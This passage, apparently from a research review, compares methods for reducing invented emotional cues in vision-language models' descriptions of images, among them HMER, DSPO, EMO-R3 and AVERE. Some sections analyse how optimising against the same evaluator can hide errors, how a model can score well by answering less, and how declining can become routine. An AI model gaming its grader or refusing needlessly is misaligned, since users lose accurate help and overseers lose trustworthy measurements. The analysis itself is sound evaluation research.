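VCD may also make answers more elaborate. Chen and colleagues found that five contrastive methods all increased the density of descriptive words. In a separate test, a more descriptive opening raised the rate of invented objects per sentence or caption from 20.0% to 31.7%, although the continuations were equally long. But the share of mentioned objects that were invented hardly changed (23.7% to 24.1%). R1-Omni's perception rate is also a share of claims, so elaboration probably isn't the main cause.

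*CONCOR* has a method that could test the hypotheses about surroundings and small cues. It presents true and false objects as options for the same question and measures how much the contrast favours the true ones. Researchers could do the same with cues, using photographs where annotators have confirmed which cue is present, and measure whether noise lowers the model's score for "lowered head" more than for "tears".

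*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach that acts inside the model. It splits the output of each attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier tokens, into a part from the image and a part from the text. When the two parts push the current word's score in opposite directions, the method weakens the text part in the heads that rely most on text. This reduced errors on five general benchmarks. It might help when the word "grieving" makes "tears" more likely but the image makes it less likely. It would probably help less when the empty platform suggests tears, because the false cue then comes from the image.

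### Asking the model to explain its answer

Xing and colleagues, who built EmotionHallucer, propose a method that uses only prompts. They call it PEP-MEK, for "Predict-Explain-Predict with Modality and Emotion Knowledge". It has three steps:

1. The model takes notes on the scene, including people's faces, posture, gaze and interactions. It also names the likely emotions, defines them and lists their typical cues.
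2. It uses the notes to answer the question with "yes" or "no".
3. It explains that answer, checks the explanation's facts and logic, and answers again.

Xing and colleagues report that models solved an average of 9.90 percentage points more pairs of true and falsified statements, though the gains they list for three models average about 10.1. The table also gives the average accuracy on single questions, calculated from their results.

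| Model | Pairs solved, before → after (%) | Single questions right, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 10.49 → 20.15 | 53.7 → 56.2 |
| Emotion-LLaMA | 9.65 → 26.03 | 49.7 → 54.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 33.44 → 37.84 | 61.8 → 63.9 |

Accuracy on single questions rose by only two to five points, so much of the gain on pairs comes from models giving the same answer to both statements less often. Emotion-LLaMA had accepted most statements, true or false. With PEP-MEK, it solved about as many pairs as random guessing would. On still images, the gains on pairs were 7.3 points for Qwen2.5-Omni, 14.0 for Emotion-LLaMA and 4.0 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. The Gemini gain amounts to only six of 150 pairs.

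The paper's worked example also gives some reason for doubt. It uses the photograph of the unsmiling man in a red tie, whom Qwen2.5-Omni had called happy. After PEP-MEK, the model correctly rejected that statement but gave the wrong reason, mainly that the statement describes one man and not the whole group.

PEP-MEK could even encourage invented cues, because the notes list what each emotion typically looks like. If a model writes that grief often involves tears, "tears" becomes part of its input. When Zeng and colleagues used the method on free explanations, the error rate for claims about body movements rose from 55.6% to 66.7% for AffectGPT and from 59.2% to 73.8% for R1-Omni. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate rose only from 10.9% to 13.0%, and its overall perception rate fell. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the method depends on how well a model follows instructions, which is plausible because a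 weaker model may confuse the typical signs of an emotion with the signs actually shown.

### Rewriting one sentence at a time

Zeng and colleagues' own method is HMER, short for "Hallucination-aware Memory-guided Emotion Reasoning". It uses the evaluator behind the Emotion Hallucination Rate (EHR) to work through an explanation sentence by sentence:

1. The model writes a sentence.
2. The evaluator judges its claims and marks the words that express unsupported ones.
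3. HMER stores the model's scores for its whole vocabulary at each marked word.
4. The model rewrites the sentence with lower scores for words that scored highly at those points. It does this up to three times, and stops early if the evaluator finds nothing wrong.
5. HMER keeps the version with the smallest share of unsupported claims, and the model continues from there.

HMER stores scores for the whole vocabulary because banning one word is not enough. If it suppressed only "aggressive", the model might write "hostile" and make the same false claim. For each word in the vocabulary, HMER takes the highest score at any marked position and converts these scores into shares that add up to 1. The new score is then

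new score = old score − λ × (word's current probability) × (word's share)

Zeng and colleagues set λ to 50. If "tears" has a probability of 0.30 and a share of 0.20, its score falls by 50 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 3 points, which makes it about 20 times less likely relative to a word with no penalty. If "sobs" has a probability of 0.03 and a share of 0.10, its score falls by only 0.15. The penalty therefore affects rarer synonyms less, and the model may still replace "tears" with "sobs", which the evaluator would then have to catch.

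The table compares the total EHR for HMER with two alternatives. Best-of-N samples several answers and keeps the one with the lowest EHR.

| Method | AffectGPT (%) | Qwen2.5-Omni (%) | R1-Omni (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.43 | 16.10 | 41.28 |
| PEP-MEK | 31.70 | 12.14 | 45.66 |
| Best-of-N | 30.78 | 13.26 | 39.81 |
| HMER | 23.52 | 12.83 | 31.47 |

HMER does much better than the other methods on the two models trained for emotion. On Qwen2.5-Omni, PEP-MEK has a lower total than HMER, and M3ID's total is about the same as HMER's, at 12.84%.

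The mix of claims affects these totals too. The published rates imply that PEP-MEK raised the share of perception claims in Qwen2.5-Omni's answers from about 30% to 57%, and this model's perception claims are more reliable than its other claims. If the share had stayed at 30%, PEP-MEK's total would have been about 13.0%, slightly worse than HMER and M3ID at about 12.8%. On AffectGPT, PEP-MEK made both perception and psychological reasoning less reliable, but the total fell because perception claims dropped from about 32% to 10% of the answer. HMER's gain on AffectGPT would still have been large with the original mix of claims, with a total of about 24.3%.

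Most of that gain is in perception, where AffectGPT's rate of unsupported claims fell from 47.6% to 28.1%. Its rate of unsupported conclusions fell only from 22.2% to 21.2%, and VCD did better, at 18.4%. HMER is therefore more promising for reducing invented cues than for reducing unsupported conclusions such as "She is grieving".

### The evaluator as guide and examiner

HMER keeps the sentences that its evaluator scores highest, and the same evaluator then scores the result. Any false claim that the evaluator tends to miss will pass both times. Suppose that 40 of 100 sentences contain an invented cue, and that the evaluator detects 32 of them and misses 8, for a reported error rate of 32%. The model then rewrites the 32 rejected sentences until the evaluator accepts them. If the rewrites have the same mix of errors as the originals, about 4 of the 32 will contain an invented cue that the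 evaluator misses. The true error rate is then about 12%, down from 40%, but the evaluator reports 0%.

The problem is worse if the evaluator consistently makes the same mistake, such as accepting a mention of tears whenever a scene looks sad. Selection would then favour sentences that mention tears. Qwen2.5-Omni is one of the judges, so when HMER corrects that model, it helps to grade its own output. Best-of-N doesn't solve this, because it selects answers with the same evaluator.

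With HMER, the F1 score for naming the emotions in a clip, which doesn't depend on the evaluator, rose from 52.2 to 55.2 for AffectGPT, from 57.3 to 58.0 for Qwen2.5-Omni and from 42.9 to 44.2 for R1-Omni. These modest gains concern only the labels. To find out whether the cues are real, people would have to check answers from before and after correction without knowing which were which.

Some corrected answers avoid errors by being less specific. In one case, AffectGPT had inferred pride or confidence from a speaker's voice and calm appearance. With HMER, it suggested a neutral state and concluded that "we cannot determine the specific emotional state". Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the method can make answers cautious or repetitive. Caution would improve an answer about the woman on the bench, but it would make an answer less informative when the clip shows the emotion clearly.

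In another example, the correction is harder to check than the original answer. Qwen2.5-Omni first described a man talking about cats as having a neutral expression and not moving significantly. The corrected answer calls his emotion positive and affectionate, based mainly on the subtitle "I love cats". It adds that his body language and facial expressions probably convey warmth, but doesn't describe any of them. The new label may well be right, but a reader can no longer compare the description with the man's face.

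HMER is also slow. It averaged 157 seconds on a data-centre GPU with up to three rewrites per sentence, and 80 seconds with at most one. That might be acceptable for preparing a dataset, but not for someone waiting for a description of a photograph. M3ID, which needs no judge, reached nearly the same total on Qwen2.5-Omni by scoring each word with and without the image.

### Checking the finished answer against the picture

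A checker can also wait until the answer is complete. *Seeing is Believing* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents VBackChecker, a model that tries to mark the exact pixels a sentence describes. It outputs a mask covering the matching part of the image or, if it finds no match, rejects the sentence and explains the conflict. A reader can inspect the mask or the explanation, which is an advantage over a bare "yes" or "no".

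Guo and colleagues trained VBackChecker on correct descriptions and on versions with an inserted error, such as the wrong colour or an object that isn't there. They then tested it on 3,000 descriptions that 18 models had written and people had checked. VBackChecker was right 62.5% of the time, but 57.3% when its training didn't include marking pixels. GPT-4o scored 63.9% when it gave only a verdict and 68.3% when it also explained its decision.

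These rates are too low for automatic correction. VBackChecker rejected 64.1% of the false descriptions but also 39.1% of the correct ones. In an explanation with two false descriptions and eight correct ones, it would reject an average of 1.3 false and 3.1 correct ones, so about seven in ten rejections would be mistakes.

The test covers objects, their attributes and the relations between them, but not emotions. VBackChecker could in principle reject "a woman with tears on her face", because no visible part of the photograph matches the tears. But given "a melancholy woman on a bench", it could mark the woman and accept the sentence, though the mask would show only where she is. It could also reject the sentence because nothing in the picture looks like melancholy, even though her posture partly supports the word. For "a melancholy scene", the correct mask might be the whole photograph,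 which would be uninformative.

Guo and colleagues describe a similar failure in an earlier model, GSVA. When asked to find a "person in white", it marked a person in black standing near a white wall. They trained VBackChecker to detect such mismatches, but melancholy isn't visible the way colour is. Changing "melancholy" to "cheerful" could test whether the word has any effect. If VBackChecker marks the same woman and accepts both sentences, it has checked only that a woman is on the bench.

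## Can training tie an interpretation to a region of the image?

A mask like VBackChecker's shows where the woman on the bench is, but not whether the model called her melancholy because of anything in that region. Several research groups have tried to tie the interpretation to the region during training, usually by rewarding the model for evidence as well as for the right answer.

### A model that grades its own evidence

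*EMO-R3* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts emotion tasks with mathematics. In mathematics, a wrong step almost always leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers also discourages wrong steps. In emotion tasks, a model's reasoning can support a different emotion from the one it gives as its answer. When the researchers had a model reread its own reasoning and name the emotion again, it often named a different one. In one example, the reasoning suggested amusement, but the original answer was fear.

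EMO-R3 has the model write three steps before its answer: what in the picture might trigger an emotion, how a human observer would respond, and whether the feeling is positive or negative and calm or excited. The model then answers two questions about its own text:

- Given the image and the first step, can this text describe the image? "Yes" earns a consistency reward.
- Given the first two steps without the image, which emotion fits the text best? An answer that matches the dataset's label earns a coherence reward.

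The label accounts for 80% of the total reward, the format for 10%, and the two new rewards for 5% each. The table shows the total reward for each of the four answers from the earlier GRPO example, where the correct label is "sad", assuming the model rejects both invented cues when it checks its text.

| Answer | Label | Cue cited | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sad | Lowered head | 1.00 | +1.06 |
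| B | Sad | Tears (invented) | 0.95 | +0.94 |
| C | Bored | Lowered head | 0.15 | −0.94 |
| D | Angry | Clenched jaw (invented) | 0.10 | −1.06 |

Training still strongly reinforces the tears in B, because the label outweighs everything else. The small reward matters much more when all four answers have the right label. If two answers cite the lowered head and two cite tears, the first pair gets a reward of 1.00 and the second 0.95, and GRPO turns this difference into advantages of +1 and −1. The method can discourage invented cues if the model identifies them as invented.

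That condition is the weak point. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026; not the Ye and colleagues who trained models on gray canvases) object in *DSPO* that a model checking itself has no outside verification and tends to confirm its own errors. If the dusk and the empty platform led the model to report tears, they may also lead it to accept the tears when it checks. EMO-R3 uses the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. Even the 72-billion-parameter version accepted about 23% of the falsified statements about photographs in EmotionHallucer, which were written by people and didn't come from the model's own mistakes.

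The wording of the question adds to the problem. A first step that mentions the bench, the bag, the dusk and the tears does broadly describe the image, so even a model that had detected the error could reasonably answer "yes".

Fang and colleagues measured only how often the final label was correct and did not count invented cues before and after training. They trained on EmoSet and tested on EmoSet, Emotion6 and WebEmo, a dataset with seven emotion categories. Ordinary GRPO averaged 60.92% accuracy. The three-step format raised this to 61.21%, and the two self-checking rewards raised it to 61.79%. The tests used samples of up to 2,000 images, so each score has a margin of error of about two percentage points or more, and the 0.58-point gain from the self-checking rewards could easily be chance.

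### Hiding the boxed evidence

DSPO, short for Diversity-Aware Subjective Policy Optimization, replaces the model's opinion of its own text with an experiment on the image. The model answers in four steps. It names the visual element that triggers the emotion and draws a box around it, describes how a human observer would respond, lists five possible emotions, and chooses one of the dataset's labels. A program then sets the visual features inside the box to zero and recalculates the probability of each listed emotion:

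drop = (probability with the region − probability without it) × (1 − box area / image area)

Suppose the model gives sadness a probability of 0.60, and the probability falls to 0.20 when the program hides a box that covers 10% of the image. The score is the drop in probability multiplied by the share of the image outside the box, or 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36. The second factor discourages the model from drawing a box around the whole image, since that box would score 0 however far the probability fell.

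The masking reward is the average drop over the five emotions. If the other four probabilities don't change, the average is 0.36 / 5 = 0.072. Ye and colleagues give this reward a weight of 0.1, so it adds about 0.007 to the total, while the correct label adds 1. The five emotions are alternatives for the same place in the text, so their probabilities sum to at most 1. This limits the average drop to 0.2 and the contribution to 0.02. As in EMO-R3, the difference can still matter in groups where the answers otherwise earn similar rewards.

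DSPO also converts the drops into weights for its other main reward, which concerns the range of emotions listed. An emotion counts for more in that reward if its probability depends on the box.

### What a fall in probability proves

The next table gives four answers about the station photograph, again with invented probabilities. All four list sadness, and the last column gives the drop for sadness alone.

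| Region boxed | Text about the region | Share of image | Probability of sadness, visible → hidden | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her head and shoulders | "Her head is lowered" | 10% | 0.60 → 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Her head and shoulders | "There are tears on her face" | 10% | 0.60 → 0.20 | 0.36 |
| The bag | "There are tears on her face" | 2% | 0.60 → 0.58 | 0.02 |
| Most of the platform and sky | "The platform is dim and empty" | 80% | 0.60 → 0.10 | 0.10 |

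The method works as intended on the third answer, where the reward is close to zero because the conclusion doesn't depend on the region the model offers as evidence. The second answer shows the method's main gap, which is that a fall in probability shows that the model relied on a region, but not that it described the region truthfully. The lowered head makes the model favour sadness, so hiding it reduces the probability, even though the sentence about the region is false.

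The same is true of misread cues. If a model has learned to treat dim light as a sign of grief, hiding the light will make grief less probable, so the reward will strengthen the mistake.

The fourth answer is true and well supported, but it scores less than a third as much as the answer that invents tears. Mood belongs to the whole scene, so a penalty for large boxes lowers the score for the correct evidence. But without some penalty, a model could box the whole image every time. A better formula might compare the chosen region with other regions of the same size, which would remove the advantage of a large box without favouring small ones.

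In practice, the second answer might not do quite as well as the first. When the program hides the region, the model's text about it stays in the prompt. "There are tears on her face" is strong evidence of sadness even without the image, and might keep the probability at 0.50 with her head hidden. The drop would then be only 0.09, which would discourage the invention. But a clear and true description such as "her head is bowed low" would also keep the probability up. A vague phrase like "her posture" might get the highest reward, because the probability would then depend more on the image.

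The method also depends on the model's boxes being well placed, and models are poor at boxing expressive cues. If the box misses the woman's lowered head, the head stays visible and an honest answer earns almost no reward. In an ablation that placed the boxes randomly, average accuracy was 57.23%, compared with 65.84% for the full method, so the model's own boxes must usually cover something relevant. The paper's prompt specifies vertical coordinates first, while its formula takes horizontal ones first, but the ablation result makes it less likely that the training code mixes them up.

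Other changes lowered accuracy nearly as much. It was 60.51% without the penalty for large boxes and 60.80% when the program replaced the hidden features with their average instead of zero. Both scores are below the 64.15% that DSPO reached with no masking. It is not obvious why averaging does so much worse than zeroing, since both hide the region. Ye and colleagues suggest that an average leaves some of the meaning in place. But zeroed features never occur in ordinary use, so part of the drop in probability may come from the disruption rather than the missing evidence.

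### A reward for several plausible emotions

DSPO's other main reward is meant to reduce excess certainty. If nine people say a picture makes them sad and six say it makes them fearful, rewarding only "sad" trains the model to treat the six responses as wrong. Ye and colleagues want the list of five emotions to reflect the range of human reactions.

Wu and colleagues compare emotions numerically by placing each one on three scales: *valence*, from unpleasant to pleasant; *arousal*, from deactivated to activated; and *dominance*, from submission to control. They take the three values for each emotion word from a lexicon of English words rated by people.

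DSPO also computes a target for each image by averaging the lexicon's values for the dataset's label with the values that a separate program assigns to a caption written by another multimodal model. The reward is high when the average of the five listed emotions is close to this target and when each emotion helps keep it close.

A simplified example uses valence alone, on a scale from 1 to 9, with a target of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. The model lists "sad" (2), "tired" (3.5) and "amused" (8). Their average is 4.5, which is 1.5 above the target.

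- Without "amused", the average is 2.75 and the distance falls to 0.25, so "amused" counts against the list.
- Without "sad", the average is 5.75 and the distance rises to 2.75, so "sad" counts in its favour.
- Without "tired", the average is 5 and the distance rises to 2, so "tired" also helps.

If every word on the list had a value of exactly 3, removing one would change nothing and the reward would be zero. The formula therefore favours some variety in the values.

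However, the formula compares averages, so it doesn't fully match the list to a distribution. With a target of 5, a list of "ecstatic" (9) and "devastated" (1) would have the right average, and each word would seem essential because removing it would leave the other far from the target. Using three scales and five emotions makes such a list less likely but doesn't rule it out.

For EmoSet, the label is the only reaction in the target from people who saw that image. If the captioning model described the platform as "heartbreaking", the target would shift towards sadness, and DSPO would train the second model to repeat the overstatement. Ye and colleagues use the annotators' own distributions only for Emotion6.

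### Better labels, but no count of invented cues

The ablation shows how much each reward contributes to label accuracy. All the models in the table trained on EmoSet.

| Rewards | EmoSet (%) | Emotion6 (%) | WebEmo (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label and format only | 75.45 | 57.91 | 49.40 | 60.92 |
| With masking | 76.10 | 58.85 | 48.91 | 61.29 |
| With the distribution reward | 75.60 | 64.25 | 52.60 | 64.15 |
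| With both | 76.65 | 66.87 | 54.00 | 65.84 |

Masking alone raised the average by 0.37 points and slightly lowered the score on WebEmo. That gain is smaller than the one EMO-R3 got from its prompt and self-checks together, so these scores are not evidence that masking is the better check. Most of the improvement came from the distribution reward. Adding masking to that reward raised the average by another 1.69 points, perhaps because the drops then also determine how much each listed emotion counts. With test samples like EMO-R3's, that gain is about the largest that chance could plausibly produce.

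The first row is also an imperfect baseline. Its figures match those for ordinary GRPO in *EMO-R3* to the second decimal place, so Ye and colleagues seem to have taken them from there. (Their main table also lists figures under supervised fine-tuning that *EMO-R3* gives for a method without any training.) If so, the model in the first row never drew boxes or listed several emotions, and some of the improvement in the other rows may come from the new answer format. The length of the list does affect accuracy. With both rewards, average accuracy was 60.57% with one emotion on the list, 65.84% with five and 62.08% with seven.

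DSPO's advantage is largest on datasets it didn't train on. Averaged over four such tests, it scored 59.38%, compared with 53.60% for EMO-R3 and 52.42% for GRPO. The paper's abstract reports the 5.8-point gain over EMO-R3 as a relative improvement of 10.8%. Supervised fine-tuning overfit badly to one dataset's labels. It scored 77.15% on EmoSet, the best result among these methods, but 34.51% on Emotion6 and 17.75% on WebEmo.

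The most convincing result concerns the spread of answers. The researchers sampled 50 answers for each Emotion6 image from the model trained on EmoSet, and compared the distribution of labels with the annotators' votes. One of their measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ p(emotion) × log [p(emotion) / q(emotion)]

Here *p* is the annotators' share and *q* the model's, and 0 means a perfect match. For the picture that makes nine people sad and six fearful, a model that answers "sadness" 49 times and "fear" once has a divergence of about 0.90, while one that answers "sadness" 35 times and "fear" 15 times has a divergence of about 0.02. The average divergence was 0.372 for DSPO, 0.650 for EMO-R3 and 0.702 for GRPO. Rewarding GRPO only for varied answers made its answers more diverse but raised the divergence to 0.884, so the target distribution matters as well as the variety.

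This is good evidence that training can bring a model's range of interpretations closer to people's, because the votes came from real annotators and the training target did not. It is weaker evidence about any single answer, because someone who asks once gets one of the 50, and its last step still names a single emotion.

Neither these tests nor the appendix measures hallucination directly. Ye and colleagues don't count unsupported claims, ask people to check the cited cues, or compare the boxes with regions that people marked. They do call one of EMO-R3's answers a hallucination. For a picture labelled "awe", the model cited dark clouds and a "heavy, oppressive environment" and answered "disgust". But if the clouds are in the picture, this may be an unusual interpretation of a real cue, which the distribution reward should allow.

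The appendix also offers a proof that DSPO maximises a lower bound on how much the model's output reveals about people's emotions. The paper says that one term in the proof represents factually accurate description, but that term is an average over everything the model writes, whether true or false. The proof assumes the link between masking and accuracy without establishing it.

DSPO was tested on an implicit concept, the emotion that an image evokes in viewers, and it made the model better at naming that emotion. It is still unknown whether the model's explanations also contain fewer invented details, such as tears. Training took only 27% longer than with EMO-R3, and the finished model runs no slower because it needs the masking only during training.

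### Boxes that someone else has checked

DSPO lets the model choose its own region. *VisualFLIP* (2026) describes an exploratory alternative in which the program hides a boxed region containing the evidence the task requires. The reward depends on how much this changes the probability of every word in the answer, not only the final label. This should help with invented cues, because the word "tears" adds nothing to the reward if hiding the woman's head leaves its probability unchanged. The method did better than rewarding accuracy alone in three of four task categories, but someone has to know in advance where the evidence is.

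*Faithful-MR1* (2026) uses a masked copy of the image differently, to find the words whose probabilities depend most on the picture. It then rewards correct answers in which the model attends to the image as it writes those words. Attending to the image doesn't guarantee a correct description, since a model can write "tears" while attending to the back of a head.

Another option is to reward accurate boxes directly. In *Thinking with Visual Grounding*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to attach a box or a point to each important object in its reasoning. They built the training data with SAM3, a model that outlines objects, and kept a list of the objects each question required. During reinforcement learning, a small VLM matches the model's boxes to this list, and the reward is the average IoU over the listed objects. Because IoU rises gradually as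 a box improves, even a poor box gets some credit, and the model can learn from small corrections.

| Test | Original model (%) | Trained with boxes, no box reward (%) | With box reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TallyBench (counting) | 33.33 | 37.24 | 38.81 |
| CountQA (counting) | 9.87 | 10.73 | 11.19 |
| VSR (spatial) | 56.65 | 66.82 | 68.08 |
| EmbSpatial (spatial) | 49.13 | 57.62 | 59.93 |
| SpatialMQA (spatial) | 25.35 | 37.64 | 38.68 |
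| MultihopSpatial (spatial) | 22.70 | 34.89 | 37.68 |

The box reward raised scores on all six tests, by 0.5 to 2.8 points. The rest of the training, which included examples of reasoning with boxes, had already produced most of the overall improvement. When the model marked points instead of boxes, the reward made no consistent difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a point gives the model less to learn from, because moving it around inside an object doesn't change the score.

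They did not test emotion, and two of their choices would cause problems there. The reward ignores boxes that match nothing on the list, because the list may leave out useful evidence. If the list for the station photograph contains the woman and the bag, and the model's boxes for them have IoUs of 0.8 and 0.7, the reward is 0.75. It stays at 0.75 if the model adds "tears" with a box around the back of her head. The prompt also lets the model skip boxes for abstract reasoning where no specific region matters, and a model could easily treat "she is grieving" as abstract reasoning.

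Penalising every unmatched box would catch the tears, but it would often punish a true cue that the list had missed.

### Rewards for citing a region

The rule can be stricter when the user supplies the regions. In *RegionReasoner* (2026), by Sun, Chen and colleagues, the model answers a series of questions about an image, and later questions refer to boxes from earlier rounds, as in "the person behind R1". The model's reasoning must repeat the coordinates of the boxes it was given. It gets up to one point for mentioning a box and up to one more for the share of cited boxes that were supplied. Inventing any coordinates halves the total. A model that cites the one required box scores 2. If it adds an invented box, it scores (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75.

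On multi-round questions built from RefCOCO+, a dataset of phrases that refer to particular objects, this reward raised the detection score from 74.8 to 78.9, and the complete method reached 80.7. RegionReasoner's advantage over the model it builds on was largest late in the dialogue, where early mistakes accumulate. In the seventh round, it scored 64.7, compared with 47.0 for the earlier model.

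Sun and colleagues tested only the detection and segmentation of objects. Their rule is good at preventing invented coordinates, but the question "What is she feeling?" comes with no box to cite. Even if the user drew a box around the woman's head, the model could copy its coordinates correctly and then describe tears that aren't there.

The complete method also rewards the reasoning for sharing keywords with a caption the model has just written. If that caption mentions tears, reasoning that repeats this detail would get a higher reward than reasoning that omits it. Keyword checks generally have a similar problem, but it is worse here because the model writes the keywords itself.

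### Checking the words as well as the region

Unlike these rewards, *Faithful GRPO* (2026) tests whether the text about a region is true. A VLM judge checks whether each reasoning step correctly describes the objects, their attributes and their positions, and whether each box contains what the text describes. A separate reward scores the placement of the boxes. In one model's reasoning, the average score for accurate description was 72.7%, so more than a quarter of the visual claims were wrong. The method treats consistency and grounding as constraints, so a correct answer can't make up for a false description.

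For the woman on the bench, such a judge could reject "tears on her face" even if the box around her head were perfect. As with HMER, though, the result depends on the judge. The paper concerns spatial reasoning, where a judge can check most claims against the picture, but it is much less clear how the same judge should mark "she is grieving".

*Ground What You See* (Pan, Gan and colleagues, 2026) tests a model's image descriptions by whether they help answer a question. The model first plans where to look and then writes a caption. A separate language model tries to answer the question from the caption alone, and the caption earns a reward if the answer is correct. A caption that gets a traffic light's colour wrong, for example, would usually lead to a wrong answer about that colour.

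Adding the caption reward improved scores on two hallucination tests, from 86.6 to 88.7 on POPE, which covers objects, and from 48.6 to 50.8 on VideoHallucer, which covers videos. Ordinary GRPO lowered the same base model's scores from 84.4 to 83.6 on POPE and from 46.5 to 42.3 on VideoHallucer. This is some of the better evidence that rewarding answers alone can increase hallucination, although training on questions about visible content reduced it in the captioning experiment described earlier.

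Pan and colleagues did not test emotion, intent or mood, and here the reward could easily backfire. Compare two captions of the station photograph:

- "A woman sits on a bench with her head lowered." The language model might answer "tired", and the caption would earn nothing.
- "A woman sits on a bench, weeping." The language model would answer "sad", and the caption would earn the full reward.

The method works for objects because a false description tends to produce a wrong answer. With emotions, an invented cue can be the most reliable way to get the right answer. If the dataset's label is "sad", a false caption that mentions weeping is more useful than an accurate one. A possible repair is to have the language model give a distribution over emotions and compare it with the votes of people who saw the picture. This would penalize the word "weeping" whenever the annotators were divided.

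### Comparing explanations with the same conclusion

The most direct way to discourage a model from inventing cues such as tears is to compare two explanations that reach the same conclusion and prefer the one that cites real evidence. Because both explanations give the same label, training has to target the cue. *AVERE* (Chaubey, Pang and colleagues, 2026) does something close to this for emotion in video. It uses preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other.

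Each rejected response in *AVERE* contains either a reasoning error, which links an emotion to an irrelevant cue, or a perception error, which reports a cue that isn't in the clip. These correspond roughly to misread and invented cues. Training also uses pairs of audiovisual inputs to teach the model which input a response belongs to, and penalizes it for relying on what the text alone suggests. For the station photograph, a suitable preference pair might be "She looks sad, because her head is lowered" and "She looks sad, because there are tears on her face". DSPO might give both responses the same reward, but a preference pair marks one as better.

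Chaubey and colleagues report relative gains of 6% to 19% on three emotion datasets that the model had not trained on. Because these gains are relative, a 10% gain on a score of 50 is only 5 points. They also built a benchmark, EmoReAlM, that tests links between cues and emotions, hallucinated cues, and agreement between picture and sound. Of the methods compared here, this one fits the problem best, because it trains on examples of faulty emotional evidence and comes with a test for it. However, it works on clips with sound, and a voice can clarify an emotion that is ambiguous in a photograph. If the preferred responses in the training pairs contain invented cues, training will also reinforce them.

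*EmoGavel* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method, training a judge to say what is wrong with an explanation. The method takes descriptions of emotion in video that people preferred and plants errors in them by reversing the emotion, changing its intensity, contradicting the evidence or leaving a piece of evidence out. The judge, based on Qwen2.5-Omni, receives the clip and two descriptions, and has to choose the better one, quote the error in the other and repair it. "Grounding" in this paper means locating the error in the text, not in the image.

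| Training | Choosing the better description (F1, %) | Locating and repairing the error (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.01 | 34.18 |
| Choices only, including planted errors | 77.13 | 45.11 |
| Choices and error locations | 79.18 | 72.84 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on choices only | 81.13 | 72.73 |
| Full method, with a reward for locating errors | 88.20 | 77.27 |

In the fourth row, reinforcement learning on choices made the judge better at choosing the better description but did little to improve its ability to locate the error. Similarly, rewarding a model for the correct emotion label doesn't improve the evidence it gives for that label. Part of the gap between the second and third rows may arise because only the judge in the third row had practised giving answers in the required form.

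The high scores for locating errors are weak evidence that the judge can check a description against the image. The planted error is the only difference between the two descriptions, so a judge that knows which one is better can find the error by comparing the texts and copy the repair from the better one. When the error was a reversed emotion, the full method scored 92.39 for locating it and 92.37 for repairing it, as would be expected if the judge were copying. An explanation that a VLM writes for a user has no corrected version to compare it with. The judge would have to look at the back of the woman's head to identify the tears as an error, and Huang and colleagues did not test whether it can do that.

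## When should a model hedge or decline to interpret an image?

Even a perfect judge couldn't recover the face of a woman photographed from behind. A model asked what she is feeling has to decide how much to say, and it has roughly four options:

- *Assert*: "She is grieving."
- *List readings with their cues*: "Her head is lowered, so she may be sad or tired, or she may be looking at something in her lap. Her face isn't visible."
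- *Describe*: "A woman sits on a bench at dusk with her back to the camera and her head lowered. There is a bag at her feet, and the platform is empty."
- *Decline*: "The photograph doesn't show her face, so I can't tell what she is feeling."

| Answer | Invented cue | Misread cue | Excess certainty | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assert | Avoided only if it cites no cues | Possible, and hidden if it cites none | Present | May believe something the picture can't establish |
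| List readings | Possible | Possible | Avoided if the list is fair | Has to weigh several readings |
| Describe | Possible | Mostly avoided | Avoided | Has to do all the interpreting |
| Decline | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | Learns almost nothing |

The claim that this photograph shows grief is hard to defend. But offering three alternative readings of a picture of a child laughing over a birthday cake would be pedantic. Nearly everyone would accept "she looks delighted" as a claim about her appearance.

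Listing several possible readings addresses overconfidence but gives the model more chances to invent something. If each cue a model cites has an independent 10% chance of being invented, an answer with three cues has a 27% chance of containing at least one invented cue. The cues can also sound better supported than they are. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.6-Flash a sentence stating someone's attitude, both models extracted acceptable phrases for at least 99% of the attitudes. The share for which they also got the polarity right and placed the boxes accurately enough was only 20.00% for GPT-5.5 and 28.75% for Gemini-3.6-Flash. A user who asks to see the evidence may therefore be shown the wrong part of the picture.

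A description can imply an interpretation through its choice of words ("slumped" instead of "lowered") or details. Mentioning the dusk and the empty platform but leaving out the bag makes the scene seem sadder, even though every detail mentioned is accurate.

Declining is safe, but how useful it is depends on the reason the model gives. If the model says "The photograph doesn't show her face," the user knows what is missing and may know to look for another picture. The user can't tell from "I can't help with that" whether the problem is the photograph, the question or a company's policy. Declining can also become routine, as in HMER's non-committal answers about clips.

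A model can score well on the answers it gives by giving fewer of them, as with the Emotion Hallucination Rate. In Chen and colleagues' test of finding attitudes from the image alone, GLM-4.1V-9B returned 1,481 attitudes where the annotators had marked 7,150. When its description matched theirs, it chose the right polarity 87.91% of the time, the best of seven open models, but its overall F1 was the worst, at 19.93. Caution was at most part of the reason for the low count, because about a quarter of the model's outputs were unreadable.

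### Confidence when observers disagree

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence should be true. Researchers can check calibration only for claims about how the woman looks to people, and the result depends heavily on what they count as correct.

In the earlier example, seven of the 15 imagined observers said that the woman seems sad. The *Brier score* is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower is better. The table gives the Brier score for three levels of confidence in "sad", first against each observer's answer and then against the most common answer alone.

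| Confidence in "sad" | Score against all 15 observers | Score against the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| 47% | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 0% | 0.47 | 1.00 |

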